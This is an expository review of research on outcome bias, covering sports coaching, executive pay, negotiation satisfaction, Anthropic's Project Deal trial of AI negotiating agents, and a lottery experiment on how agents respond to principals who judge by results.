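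Gurdal and colleagues also expected the habit to weaken as people got used to the experiment. The versions with real costs ran for 25 rounds, and the effect was, if anything, stronger in the later ones. Perhaps 25 rounds are too few to undo a habit formed over a lifetime of dealing with agents whose work was out of sight. But regret over the missed option would also produce the main pattern, without any rule about hidden research, and the principals' reported feelings about each choice did rise and fall with their payments. The theory of hidden research plausibly explains where the habit comes from, but this experiment can't establish that it is right.

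Gurdal and colleagues argue that blaming agents for bad results is not irrational, because a general habit of doing so keeps agents careful. They accept that it isn't the best policy in their own experiment, where principals could see everything relevant.

### A transcript that nobody reads

Suppose an AI delegate keeps a full transcript of a car sale, including its searches and its estimate that the buyer had an 80% chance of staying. The seller could read the transcript, but she only sees that the buyer left and gives a thumbs down. Because she hasn't read it, she is in the same position as if it didn't exist, so she doesn't show outcome bias in the strict sense. Her decision not to read it is reasonable because the sale is over, reading would take time, and most of the benefit of a better-informed rating would go to other people.

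The developer, by contrast, may already have both the transcript and the price. If the seller's rating depends only on the price, it fails Holmström's test because it gives the developer no new information about the delegate's choices. The rating could still be a useful measure of something missing from the records, such as how much the lost sale hurt the seller.

A developer can also learn more from results than any single seller can, because the same model may handle thousands of sales. With a $5,000 limit and the original odds, holding firm brings in $480 on average and the measured offer $500. Over 100 sales, luck typically shifts the average for holding firm by about $24, enough to hide the $20 difference. Over 10,000 sales, the shift is only about $2.40, so the measured offer is clearly better. Results are then a good guide if the developer averages the dollars. Averaging the sellers'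 ratings would lead to the same conclusion only if the ratings rose and fell in proportion to the dollars.

Hidden effort is a weaker reason for judging an AI delegate by results than for judging a human agent that way. If the log shows whether the delegate looked up similar cars, nobody needs to infer it from the price.

Some sellers may read the transcript only when a sale goes wrong. Similarly, Baron and Hershey observe that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Four in five of the delegates that wrongly held firm would keep their buyers, so these sellers would never read their transcripts. Even if the sellers judged every transcript they read perfectly, they would still praise most of these mistakes.

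Sellers who read the transcript may still judge imperfectly. In an experiment on predicting bankruptcies, Fisher and colleagues found that evaluators who could observe the decision process were less affected by the outcome. But Baron and Hershey's raters had all the relevant information, and the result still swayed them. Even an ideal reader couldn't tell from the transcript whether the delegate's 80% estimate was accurate, because only the results of many similar sales can show how often buyers stay.

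## Are employees, managers and financial advisors rewarded for luck in practice?

Employers, club owners and investors rarely know the odds faced by the people working for them. To test whether they reward luck, researchers look for factors that affected a result and that the person being judged could not control, but the evaluator could have taken into account. Sport has the best examples, because matches are frequent, statisticians record nearly everything that happens, and mistakes cost clubs money. Business and finance have fewer examples, and there is even less evidence on personal financial advisers.

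### Shots that hit the post

When a football shot hits the post, a few centimetres decide whether it goes in. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) uses such shots to compare players who did almost exactly the same thing. Gauriot and Page explain in The Conversation that they collected more than 13,000 shots that hit the goal frame, of which 2,387 went in, and matched the scoring shots with unsuccessful shots from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. The two groups of players did not differ in skill or performance, so chance effectively decided who scored.

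Sports journalists still rated the scorers much higher for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. The scorers did not play better afterwards, and there had been no sign beforehand that they would.

The journalists may reasonably count a lucky goal in their marks for the match, because a goal helps the team however it went in. The coaches' choice is harder to defend because it concerns the next match, where the lucky goal no longer counts.

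According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page works, a lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. The bounce of the ball was not evidence of either group's skill, so it should not have changed a coach's opinion of either. If it had been, the larger effect on newcomers would have been sensible, since new evidence should change a coach's opinion of a newcomer more than his opinion of a veteran.

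American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* gives a rough idea of how much scoring may affect playing time. Players who scored from a big chance averaged 67 minutes in their next game, while those who missed one averaged 61. Finishing a big chance takes some skill, though, so this comparison separates luck from skill less well than the one between shots that hit the post.

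The reward for a narrow success also depends on who achieves it. Woo-Mora and Kamel (2026), in *Skin Tone Penalties*, compared narrowly scored goals with narrow misses and found that scoring raised the match ratings of light-skinned players more than those of darker-skinned players. A rater who was only adding the value of a goal to the player's mark would have no reason to give light-skinned players a larger increase.

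### Close games

A basketball coach chooses five players to start each game and can change them if the last game went badly. A heavy defeat is a good reason to change them, but a one-point defeat is not much different from a one-point win. NBA teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) tested how coaches respond to narrow wins and losses. Across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely, in relative terms, to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win, according to Price's article *The Blame Game* in Behavioral Scientist. The chance of a change dropped suddenly between losing by one point and winning by one. It should have fallen smoothly as the score improved if coaches were responding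 to how well the team had played.

Lefgren, Platt and Price also looked at free throws, the unguarded shots that a team gets after certain fouls. A coach has almost no control over how accurately the other team shoots them. Yet when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. With 25 free throws a game, that difference in accuracy is worth about two and a half points.

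Coaches don't seem to lower opponents' free-throw accuracy by telling players to foul bad shooters. If they did, some teams would consistently face inaccurate shooters, and they don't. Betting markets can't predict this kind of luck, since the point spread they set before a game has almost no correlation with it.

The 2011 working paper of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* studied American football instead, using 5,661 games over 25 seasons. Coaches must decide how often to pass the ball and how often to run with it. They stayed closer to the previous week's balance after a narrow win than after a narrow loss. They also changed how their team attacked when the defence had failed. They reacted as much to expected results as to surprises, although an expected result gives a coach little reason to change his mind.

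The three economists model such a coach as someone who learns correctly from the score and then counts the result a second time. In terms of the odds that his current plan is the right one:

odds after the game = odds before × evidence in the score × k after a win (or ÷ k after a loss)

An unbiased coach has k = 1. Suppose he is 55% sure of his plan, the right plan wins by 4 points on average, the wrong one loses by 2, and luck typically shifts the score by 12 points. He is still 55% sure after a one-point win and 53% sure after a one-point loss, so he should keep the plan either way. If k were 1.5, he would be 65% sure after the same win but only 43% sure after the same loss, so the loss would make him drop the plan.

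The economists estimate that hasty line-up changes lead to about one extra loss a season for each NBA team, according to BYU News, which their own university publishes. This estimate comes from a model, so it is less certain than the change in line-ups itself. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found that change again in the NBA and similar patterns in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football.

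The result is in one way more striking because these coaches were largely judging their own plans, and people might be expected to excuse themselves for bad luck. But a coach who has just lost may change something to show his players and employers that he is responding, even if he doesn't think the change will help.

### Sacking the football manager

A football manager picks the team and its tactics, and a disappointed club can replace him mid-season. In *Outcome bias in managerial decisions*, Van Ours (2026) asked whether clubs do this because the team has played badly or because it has had bad results. He studied the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2017 to 2025. The working-paper version, *For What It's Worth* (2025), gives the details and covers 264 replacements.

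He first used bookmakers' odds to work out how many points a club could expect from each match. A win earns three points and a draw earns one, so a team with a 50% chance of winning and a 25% chance of drawing can expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 points. If it loses, it falls 1.75 points short. Adding up these differences shows how far a club has fallen behind expectations since the start of the season.

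He then measured how well the team had played using expected goals. This statistic gives each shot the probability that an average player would score from it, based on thousands of earlier shots from similar positions. If one team's shots add up to two expected goals and the other's to one, the first team would earn about two points on average from such a match, but it could still lose 1–0 and earn none.

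Finally, he tested whether points or expected points from the last three matches better predicted a replacement, after allowing for the season as a whole. Points predicted replacement in all five leagues, but expected points did so only in Germany, and not there when he used the last four matches. The season as a whole also mattered. The rate of replacement was about 39% higher in England and about 63% higher in Germany for each point that a club had fallen short of expectations.

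The contrast between results and performance is weaker than this summary suggests. In France and Germany, points and expected points had estimated effects of about the same size, but the effect of expected points was measured less precisely. The difference is clearer in England, Italy and Spain. Expected goals also don't account for how good the players are at finishing, so a board might learn something from results that the statistic leaves out. Bookmakers presumably take recent form into account, so the measure for the whole season may already include some of the effect of playing badly.

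Van Ours's later study of the Dutch league, *Dust in the Wind* (2026), found that once the bookmakers' odds were known, neither the points nor the expected points from a team's last three matches helped to predict its next result. A bad run therefore gives a board little information about what will happen next. Yet each extra point from those three matches lowered the rate at which managers were replaced by about a third, while the quality of play in those matches had no clear effect.

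Over the whole season, however, Dutch boards gave the team's play about as much weight as its results. Van Ours suggests that boards are more emotional in the short run and more thoughtful when they have time. This is plausible, but the Dutch study includes only 31 replacements, and he had not found the same pattern in the five larger leagues.

*Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest evidence on dismissals. It measures luck by injuries among opposing teams' players rather than by expected goals. A manager is unlucky when he happens to face opponents at full strength, and anyone at his club can look up which opposing players were missing. Clubs were still more likely to dismiss managers after this kind of bad luck.

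A football team that has been unusually unlucky will probably have ordinary luck next, whoever is in charge. Because of this regression to the mean, a board that sacks an unlucky manager will often see results improve and think it was right. In the five large leagues, clubs that replaced a manager after a poor run earned between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match afterwards. To allow for regression to the mean, van Ours compared seasons in which Dutch clubs replaced their manager with equally disappointing seasons in which the same clubs kept him. Points per match rose by 0.21 after a replacement and by 0.38 without one. The difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that sacking managers does harm, but it gives no sign that it helps.

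One reason clubs keep replacing managers is that boards are judged by results too. As van Ours points out, if the board replaces the manager, supporters will call it wise if results improve and will at least credit it with trying if they don't. If the board keeps him, supporters will blame it if results get worse, and few will notice if they improve. A board member who knew the manager had been unlucky might therefore still vote to replace him.

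Van Ours also shows that replacing a manager can be a sensible gamble. Suppose managers' ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a club needs at least 0.6 to avoid disaster. A manager with an ability of 0.55 is better than the average replacement (0.5), but he is certain to fail. A new manager has a 40% chance of being good enough, so the club should make the change. This explains why a desperate club might sack a slightly above-average manager, but not why it should base the decision on three recent results rather than on how the team played.

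### Executives and other careers

Football managers who lose their jobs often find new ones quickly, sometimes in the same league and season. Dismissal is more serious for company executives. Van Ours cites a 1989 study by Gilson in which executives who were replaced did not find work at another firm for at least three years.

Luck also affects what executives earn. Oil companies make more money when the price of oil rises, but no single chief executive sets that price, so a board that wanted to reward skill would compare the company with its rivals. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that boards don't fully do this. According to van Ours's summary of their evidence, oil executives' pay depended partly on the oil price, and there were some signs that boards always rewarded good luck but did not always punish bad luck.

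The study, subtitled *The Ones Without Principals Are*, found that pay depended more on luck in companies where no strong shareholder kept watch over the chief executive. It suggests that executives are rewarded for luck more because they can influence their own pay, using a good year as an excuse, than because others mistake their luck for skill.

The main alternative explanation is that boards raise pay to keep executives from leaving. When oil is expensive, rival companies can offer an executive more, and a board that ignores this may lose a good one. A board that wanted to keep its executives would pay more in a boom even if it knew the boom was luck. This could also explain why pay falls less easily than it rises, since a company risks losing an executive by cutting her pay in a bad year. But well-governed companies compete for the same executives, so if they pay less for luck, competition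 can't be the whole explanation.

Dismissals are harder to explain as an attempt to retain people. Jenter and Kanaan (2015) found that boards were more likely to fire chief executives after downturns in their industry, so some lost their jobs because of events beyond their control. A particular board might be right that a crisis shows who can cope with one, or that a shrinking industry needs a different kind of leader. The second reason may justify replacing someone who has done nothing wrong, but it would then be unfair to describe the dismissal as a judgment of her performance.

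Replacing an executive doesn't reliably improve results. Van Ours describes a review by Hilger and colleagues (2013) of 91 studies published between 1960 and 2010. The review found no average effect of executive turnover distinguishable from zero. One explanation in the review is that companies dismiss executives to please investors, much as football boards may sack managers to please supporters.

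A little luck early in a career can have lasting effects. Gauriot and Page describe a study of young researchers in the Netherlands who applied for a postdoctoral grant. Those who only just qualified were 50% more likely to become professors than those who only just missed out, even though they did not publish more in the following years. They also won much more funding later. Committees may have taken the first grant as a sign of ability, although researchers on either side of the cut-off were probably much alike. But a grant also gives researchers time and contacts, which may help their careers without increasing their number of publications.

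### Funds and financial advisers

Investors choosing a fund usually start with its past returns, which depend on risk as well as skill. Suppose that 100 fund managers have no skill. Fifty run cautious funds, whose yearly returns typically land within 5 percentage points of the market's, and fifty run bold funds, whose returns typically land within 15. If the returns follow a bell curve, about eight of the bold funds will beat the market by 15 points or more in any year, and probably none of the cautious ones will. The top-ranked funds will therefore all be bold ones. About eight other bold funds will trail the market by 15 points or more, but investors looking for a winner have no reason to study those.

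Heuer, Merkle and Weber (2017), in *Fooled by Randomness*, found that investors do mistake risk-taking for skill. Unlike Baron and Hershey's raters, investors have some reason to judge by results, but they give those results too much weight when the fund is volatile. Suppose a manager is skilled enough to beat the market by an average of 2 points a year. If he runs a cautious fund of the kind described above, his average lead would take about 25 years to reach twice the typical error due to luck. If he runs a bold one, it would take about 225 years.

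People also abandon good investments after bad luck. In an experiment by Ratner and Herbst (2005), described in Lefgren and colleagues (2011), students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most chose that one, saw how it had done, and then chose again. Of those who had been unlucky, 23% switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had been lucky. These students were judging their own choice, so a client who can blame an advisor might be even more willing to switch.

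Most of the field evidence in finance concerns funds, however, and clients may judge advisers differently. A fund investor may know the manager only through performance figures, while an adviser's client has talked to him and may trust him enough to forgive a bad year. But the client also got the advice from him in person and may feel let down. Laboratory ratings of imaginary advisers suggest that results have a strong effect, though those raters had no relationship with the advisers. A good field test would compare how many clients left the same adviser after getting the same advice shortly before or shortly after a market fall.

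### Could these evaluators have been right?

The laboratory experimenters designed their studies to rule out sensible inference about skill. Field researchers can confidently rule it out only where the luck had no connection with the skill being judged, as with opponents' free throws, injuries to opponents and the bounce of a ball off the post. A coach or board that responded to these events was not making a sensible inference about skill, even if it believed it was.

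The only remaining excuse for ignoring luck is that allowing for it takes effort. That may excuse a fan, but a club about to pay off a manager's contract has the resources to check which players were injured. These decision-makers were also experienced professionals with a great deal at stake, so it is hard to dismiss the laboratory results as the errors of students new to the task.

Other findings are easier to explain as reasonable behavior. A club that reacts to results rather than expected goals may be responding to something real that expected goals don't measure. Boards that pay for luck may be trying to keep their executives, and investors who chase returns have some evidence, though it is weak. Many of these evaluators also have to answer to somebody else, which most of the laboratory raters did not. The laboratory ratings are therefore a better guide to what people believe about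 an agent, while field decisions show what happens to the agent.

In field studies, the effects that clearly come from luck are often small. A ten-point change in opponents' free-throw accuracy moved the chance of a new line-up by half a percentage point, whereas luck made a large difference to agents' pay in the Tilburg investment experiment. The measures are too different to compare exactly, but luck probably matters less to a basketball coach because he has watched his players for months, and one lucky night is a small part of what he knows about them. A seller with one car is much more like the principals in Tilburg, because she has only a single result to go on.

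## How do people judge a negotiator from the deal brought back?

A seller whose agent sold her car for $5,500 doesn't know the buyer's limit, so she can't tell how much of the available surplus he won. To judge whether the price is good, she has to compare it with some other result, called her reference point. This might be the price she was hoping for, the buyer's opening offer, or what a neighbour got for a similar car. She will think her agent did well if she compares $5,500 with her own limit of $5,000, but she will be disappointed in him if she was hoping for $6,000.

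In *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002) found that negotiators who focused on their target price got better deals than those who focused on the worst price they would accept, but were less satisfied. Reminding them of that worst price after the deal was done raised their satisfaction. If clients react the same way, a client who gives her agent an ambitious target may get more money but rate him lower.

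### A quick yes

People can also feel differently about the same price depending on how the negotiation went. *Relief versus Regret* (Kray and Gelfand, 2009) describes an experiment by Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec (2002) in which a shopkeeper asks a customer to make an offer for an Oriental rug. In one version he accepts immediately, and in the other they haggle before agreeing on the same price. People were much less satisfied when the shopkeeper accepted immediately, because they thought about how they could have done better. *What makes negotiators happy* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004) reports that people whose first offer was accepted were less satisfied even when they had earned more.

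Their disappointment is partly reasonable, because a quick yes is evidence about the other side's limit. Suppose that half of all buyers would pay up to $7,000 for the car and half only $5,600. When the agent asks for $5,500, four in five of the first group agree at once, but only one in five of the second group do. The rest haggle but end up paying the same price. A quick yes therefore raises the probability that the buyer would have paid $7,000 from 50% to 80%. On average, a buyer who agrees at once would have paid up to 0.8 × $1,500 + 0.2 × $100 = $1,220 more, compared with $380 more for a buyer who haggles. So after a quick yes, it is fair to suspect that the agent asked for too little.

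That suspicion would be misplaced in the measured-or-firm choice, where the agent already knew the odds and knew that any buyer would accept $5,500. He expected a quick yes, so his client learns nothing new about his decision when he gets one. If the quick yes disappoints her anyway, she will rate him lower for choosing the option that was worth more on average.

Some people are relieved by a quick yes. Kray and Gelfand asked 34 students (18 women and 16 men) to imagine negotiating a salary with an employer. In one version they asked for $50,000 and got it at once, and in the other they asked for $54,000 and settled on $50,000 after 20 minutes of haggling. Women were more relieved when the employer accepted at once (5.3 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 after haggling). Men leaned the other way, but that difference could be due to chance. This is weak evidence because the sample was small,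 and relief is not the same as satisfaction. The result also may not carry over to clients, whose agents do the haggling for them.

### What other people got

Novemsky and Schweitzer ran five studies of how people judge a deal when they have little to compare it with. In one, 188 business students bargained in pairs over a used truck. Every seller had another buyer willing to pay $3,500, and every buyer could get another truck for $5,500. Because these alternatives were the same for every pair, a higher price always meant a better deal for the seller and a worse one for the buyer. Yet price explained less than 1% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and about 6% in sellers'.

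The students' guesses about how they had done compared with others in the same role explained much more, about 23% for buyers and 17% for sellers. Nobody had told them what the others got. Some of them may have been pleased for other reasons and then assumed they had done well.

Another of the studies dealt with that problem by controlling which price students heard. After a similar exercise, the experimenters pretended to start the discussion too early and asked one pair to announce their price. It was $4,500 in some groups and higher in others, nearly always $5,500. Buyers averaged 12.9 out of 22 on a combined satisfaction score after hearing the high price and 11.8 after hearing the low one. Sellers averaged 11.8 after the high price and 12.9 after the low one. Each difference narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test, so this study would not be convincing on its own.

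The later studies found larger effects, though with imaginary purchases. Novemsky and Schweitzer asked 265 people at a railway station to imagine paying $80 for an old coin when they would have paid up to $110. Some then learned what a friend had paid for a very similar coin, or the lowest price the seller would have taken. The table gives the average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 9, of people who learned at most one of these prices.

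| What the buyer learned afterwards | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.7 |
| A friend had paid $100 | 7.3 |
| A friend had paid $60 | 4.4 |
| The seller would have taken $70 | 4.7 |
| The seller would have taken $30 | 3.1 |

It makes sense to consider a friend's price, because it is evidence of what the coin is worth. But the friend's price still mattered after Novemsky and Schweitzer controlled for what people thought the coin was worth, so people also seem to enjoy having done better than somebody else.

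In the fourth row, buyers who paid $80 and learned that the seller would have taken $70 were somewhat less satisfied than those who learned nothing, even though they had won $30 of the $40 available. With about 30 people in each group, this difference could be chance. A follow-up with 155 students suggests that buyers minded missing the other $10, rather than feeling guilty about winning more than the seller. Students were happiest when the seller would have gone no lower than $80 and unhappiest when he would have taken $50, even though the $80 price then split the surplus equally.

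This makes it difficult for an agent who wants to be judged fairly to decide whether to reveal the other side's limit. The client needs it to work out how well the agent bargained, but learning it may make her less happy with a good deal. The agent can more easily use other people's prices to his advantage, since he can choose which ones to mention. Novemsky and Schweitzer point out that a car salesperson can pick a flattering comparison from all previous sales.

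An independent valuation weakens the effect of knowing what a friend paid, but doesn't remove it. In the last study, 202 airline passengers read about the same coin, and some also read an expert's valuation. Without a valuation, people whose friend had paid more were 2.6 points happier than those whose friend had paid less. The gap shrank to 1.6 points when the expert valued the coin at $120, and almost disappeared when he valued it at $45, which meant they had overpaid.

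Novemsky and Schweitzer excluded pairs who failed to agree from both truck studies, so their results cover good and bad prices but not lost sales. A lost sale is much easier to judge than a price, because a seller may not know whether $5,600 is a better performance than $5,500, but she can see that getting nothing is worse than either. If she reacts strongly to losing the buyer and barely reacts to an extra $100, her ratings will favour moderate offers. Disappointment when a buyer accepts quickly would lower her ratings of those offers, and none of these studies measured the two effects together.

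### When someone else did the bargaining

Everyone in these studies judged a bargain they had struck themselves or imagined striking. Novemsky and Schweitzer cite work by Larrick and Wu showing that negotiators tend to assume they won most of the surplus. A client has less reason to be this generous in judging her agent, and she can blame the agent if the price disappoints her. But she also didn't see how hard the buyer pushed back. Other people's prices probably matter to her too, since they are relevant to the deal no matter who made it, but how much they matter is a guess.

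Research on representatives has focused mostly on what they do, rather than on how their constituents, the people they negotiate for, rate them. For example, Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton's 1979 experiment studied how negotiators behave when their constituents are watching. Willard notes in *Judgment and decision-making bias in representative negotiation selection and evaluation* that little research exists on how constituents choose and rate their representatives.

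The most direct evidence comes from a thesis, *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation*. Its first study used an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Constituents preferred representatives whose offers matched their expectations. Whether the offer matched also affected how they rated a representative's performance and how willing they were to rehire them, regardless of the outcome. It made no difference whether an unexpected offer was above or below expectations, and constituents did not learn to overcome this habit.

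These constituents judged how the representative bargained, but by a poor standard. If a seller expects her agent to ask for $6,000 and he asks for $5,500 because he sees that the buyer is about to leave, his unexpected request may show skill. The finding doesn't rule out outcome bias, because an effect that appears whatever the outcome can exist alongside an effect of the outcome itself. In the Heidelberg investment experiment, whether the agent had followed the principals' request mattered to them mainly when the investment had failed.

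Clients can also judge how an agent treated them. Researchers on procedural justice study how much people care about fair treatment by police, courts and other authorities, as well as about the decision they get. *Perceptions of Fairness and Satisfaction in Lawyer-Client Interactions Among Young Offenders* applied this to lawyers by surveying 168 offenders aged 14 to 21 in Hong Kong. Their satisfaction depended most on whether they could take part in their case and whether they trusted their lawyer. Those with private lawyers were also more satisfied than those with duty lawyers.

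It makes sense for a young defendant to value being heard, and he is much better at judging whether his lawyer listened than at judging a legal argument. But a survey like this can't completely separate the effect of how the lawyer treated him from the effect of the sentence. A defendant who got a light sentence may remember his lawyer as more trustworthy than he would have after a heavy one.

Some clients see very little of how their lawyer works. Welsh and Shestowsky write that the advocates who first urged courts to adopt mediation for civil cases assumed that lawyers negotiated settlements without their clients present. An absent client can judge how her lawyer spoke to her before and after the negotiation, but she can judge the bargaining only from his account and the settlement.

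Sales managers often judge salespeople by the deals they bring in, and don't seem to allow enough for circumstances. Henson, Johnston and Morgan, in *Evaluations, Attributions, Expectations*, describe two experiments by Mowen and colleagues, one with MBA students playing sales managers and one with 120 real sales managers. Both groups tended to ignore how hard the selling task had been. A difficult task, like a buyer with a low limit, can leave a good salesperson with a poor result.

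A 1993 experiment by Marshall and Mowen came closer to isolating luck. A salesperson decided which of two companies to pursue for a large order, and then either won the order or didn't. The result affected how people rated his choice only if he had pursued the company less likely to buy, in which case they rated the choice higher when he won the order. But their ratings of his ability, effort and promotion prospects depended only on the result, even though they knew which company he had chosen. Some thought he might have had inside information, which would have made it reasonable to learn something from the result.

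Choosing a customer is different from bargaining with one, and no published experiment appears to have tested how clients rate a negotiator when the offers and their odds are the same and only the other side's decision to accept or walk away varies. Clients would probably rate an unlucky negotiator lower, given how people treat unlucky doctors, investors and salespeople.

### Better deals, similar ratings

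Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, tested whether people notice that one negotiator is better than another. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded in four markets, two with only Opus agents and two with a random mix of Opus and Haiku agents.

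Opus agents made about two more deals per person than Haiku agents and also got the better prices described earlier ($2.68 more for sellers and $2.45 less for buyers). People made just under three sales and three purchases per market on average, so the price differences add up to a little under $15 per person. Anthropic showed people their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results before revealing which market was real or how the markets differed.

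Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked the Opus results higher, and 11 the Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Opus users also rated their individual deals about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance too.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the survey was too small to establish that. At least 20 of the 28 respondents would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 70% of people really preferred it, a sample of this size would reach that threshold only about half the time. The estimate for individual deals is similarly imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly half a point either way. People may have had a moderate preference for Opus that the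 survey missed.

The nearly identical fairness ratings (4.05 and 4.06) may be even less informative than they look. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the seller and the buyer, deals that favoured Opus sellers and deals that favoured Opus buyers would have pulled the average in opposite directions, and it could have stayed near the middle even if people noticed that the deals were lopsided.

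The participants were also unusual in that they had volunteered, worked for the company that makes the agents, and had each been given $100 to spend. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and reached the ranking questions, but only 52 finished it. Enthusiasm for Claude probably raised the ratings of both models, so it is a bigger problem for the finding that 46% would pay for such a service than for the comparison between Opus and Haiku. Dropout from the survey could have distorted either result.

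Even if the participants truly had no preference, they weren't necessarily making a mistake. One had asked his agent to come across as nice and not as a haggler, because he would be trading with colleagues. He might not have wanted a few more dollars at their expense. The four sets of results also contained different goods, so someone who got a book she wanted may reasonably have cared more about the book than the price.

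With those reservations, Project Deal suggests that people can miss real differences between negotiators when they rate them without a clear standard of comparison. The participants may have given much the same ratings to better and worse bargaining, which is a different failure from outcome bias, where a client changes her rating when only luck has changed. The same client could make both mistakes, failing to notice that one agent regularly gets her a few dollars less and then punishing a good agent for a single lost sale.

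Teachers of negotiation can use a better standard. Fisher and Siegel describe how some grade students by comparing each one's result with those of others who negotiated the same side of the same problem, as in duplicate bridge, where different players are dealt the same cards. Participants in Project Deal could make a similar comparison because the market was run four times, but they weren't told which model had done the bargaining, and they had to compare whole sets of purchases and sales rather than single prices.

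People can see a negotiator's style more easily than its skill. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and the sellers among them got about $6 more per item. But almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and Anthropic found no significant benefit from the aggressive instructions themselves, for sellers or for buyers. If owners rate AI delegates the way constituents in the ultimatum game rated their representatives, some will reward a delegate for bargaining as toughly as they expected, even if it gains them nothing.

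Ratings can still reveal mistakes that prices don't. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The price might have been excellent, but he could see at once that he didn't need it.

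## Do agents change their choices when they expect to be judged by results?

An agent who knows that his principal will judge him by the result can choose what is most likely to look good afterwards instead of what is best for her. Loewenfeld's *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (2024) gives the example of a politician deciding whether to build a dike. Floods are rare, so the dike will usually look like a waste of money, and voters who judge by results will usually punish whoever built it. The politician may do better by not building it, even if those same voters wanted it beforehand.

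### A worse lottery that usually pays more

Loewenfeld reduces the problem to a choice between two lotteries. The agent picks one, and the principal gets whatever it pays. One of three equally likely states of the world determines what each lottery pays.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good lottery | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Dominated lottery | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The good lottery's best, middle and worst payoffs are each 1 higher than the dominated lottery's, but the dominated lottery pays more in two of the three states. "Dominated" means that it is never more likely to pay at least a given amount, and for some amounts it is less likely to. Nobody who simply wants more money should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk.

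In Loewenfeld's model, the principal wants to reward a good choice, but once she knows the result she gives too much weight to the state that occurred. Call this extra weight w. It runs from 0, for a principal with no outcome bias, to 1, for a principal who considers only the result. If each extra euro is worth the same to her, she rewards the agent when

w × (what his lottery paid − what the other paid) + (1 − w) × (his lottery's average − the other's average) > 0

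If state 2 occurs, the dominated lottery pays 4 more than the good one, although its expected value is 1 lower. The principal therefore rewards an agent who chose it if 4w > 1 − w, that is, if w exceeds 0.2. The same holds in state 3. Above that threshold, an agent gets his reward two times in three if he picks the dominated lottery, but only one time in three if he picks the good one.

The calculation changes if principals differ and the agent doesn't know which kind he has. Suppose that a share f of them are fully biased and the rest are unbiased. Unbiased principals always reward the good lottery and never the dominated one, so

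chance of a reward for the good lottery = (1 − f) + f/3

chance of a reward for the dominated lottery = 2f/3

The dominated lottery then pays the agent better only if more than three quarters of principals are biased. The threshold is above half because unbiased principals reward the good choice every time, while biased ones reward the bad choice only two times in three.

An agent can't use the average amount of bias to decide which lottery to choose. If every principal gave the result a weight of 0.59, the agent would get the reward twice as often by choosing the dominated lottery as by choosing the good one. If 59% of principals were fully biased and 41% were unbiased, the average weight would be the same, but the agent would get the reward 61% of the time with the good lottery and 39% with the dominated one.

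A principal could also reward an agent badly because of hindsight bias, if she thinks the agent should have predicted the result. Danz and colleagues studied principals with this bias in 2015. Loewenfeld's principals had less opportunity to make this error because they could see the odds when they decided.

### How principals rewarded their agents

Loewenfeld ran the experiment in Toulouse with 282 people, half of them principals and half agents. The lotteries paid up to about €20 and came in four main pairs. In one pair, the good lottery was worth 45 cents more on average than the dominated one, so a weight of 0.05 on the result was enough for a principal to favour the dominated lottery. In another pair, the difference was €5.23 and the principal needed a weight of about 0.9.

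For each choice the agent might make, the principal decided whether to give a €10 bonus to that agent or to another agent picked at random. Some principals decided separately for each state that might occur, while others had to decide based on the choice alone.

The principals could tell which lottery was better, since they took the good one 94% of the time when they later chose for themselves. Those who decided on the bonus without knowing the result gave it 86% of the time for the good lottery and 34% of the time for the dominated one, so their agents had a strong reason to choose the good one.

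Agents had much less reason to choose the lottery their principal preferred when the principal knew the result. In the 45-cent pair, after allowing for what the lotteries paid, that choice raised the chance of a bonus by only 5 percentage points if the principal knew the result, compared with 38 points if not. In the €5.23 pair, it raised the chance by 21 points, compared with 61. Brownback and Kuhn's dice experiment had given weak evidence that people care less about an agent's contribution once they know the result, and Loewenfeld's evidence is much stronger.

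In the 45-cent pair, agents had a slight reason to choose the dominated lottery. When it paid more than the good lottery in two states out of three, principals gave the bonus for it about 6 percentage points more often. Loewenfeld reports averages of 67% and 61%, but the exact size of the gap is doubtful, because the single-state figures for the dominated lottery run from 17% to 83% and so imply an average of 61% at most. Loewenfeld also rearranged the payoffs so that the good lottery paid more in two states out of three, without changing either lottery's odds. Principals then no longer favoured the dominated lottery, so they were comparing what they got with what they had missed, and not just reacting to the amount they received.

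### How biased were they?

Loewenfeld's two estimates of the principals' bias seem to conflict on whether the agent in the example should choose the dominated lottery. If all principals are assumed to be equally biased, their weight on the result is 59%, far above the 20% needed for him to choose it. If each principal is assumed to be either fully biased or unbiased, about 66% are fully biased, below the 75% needed.

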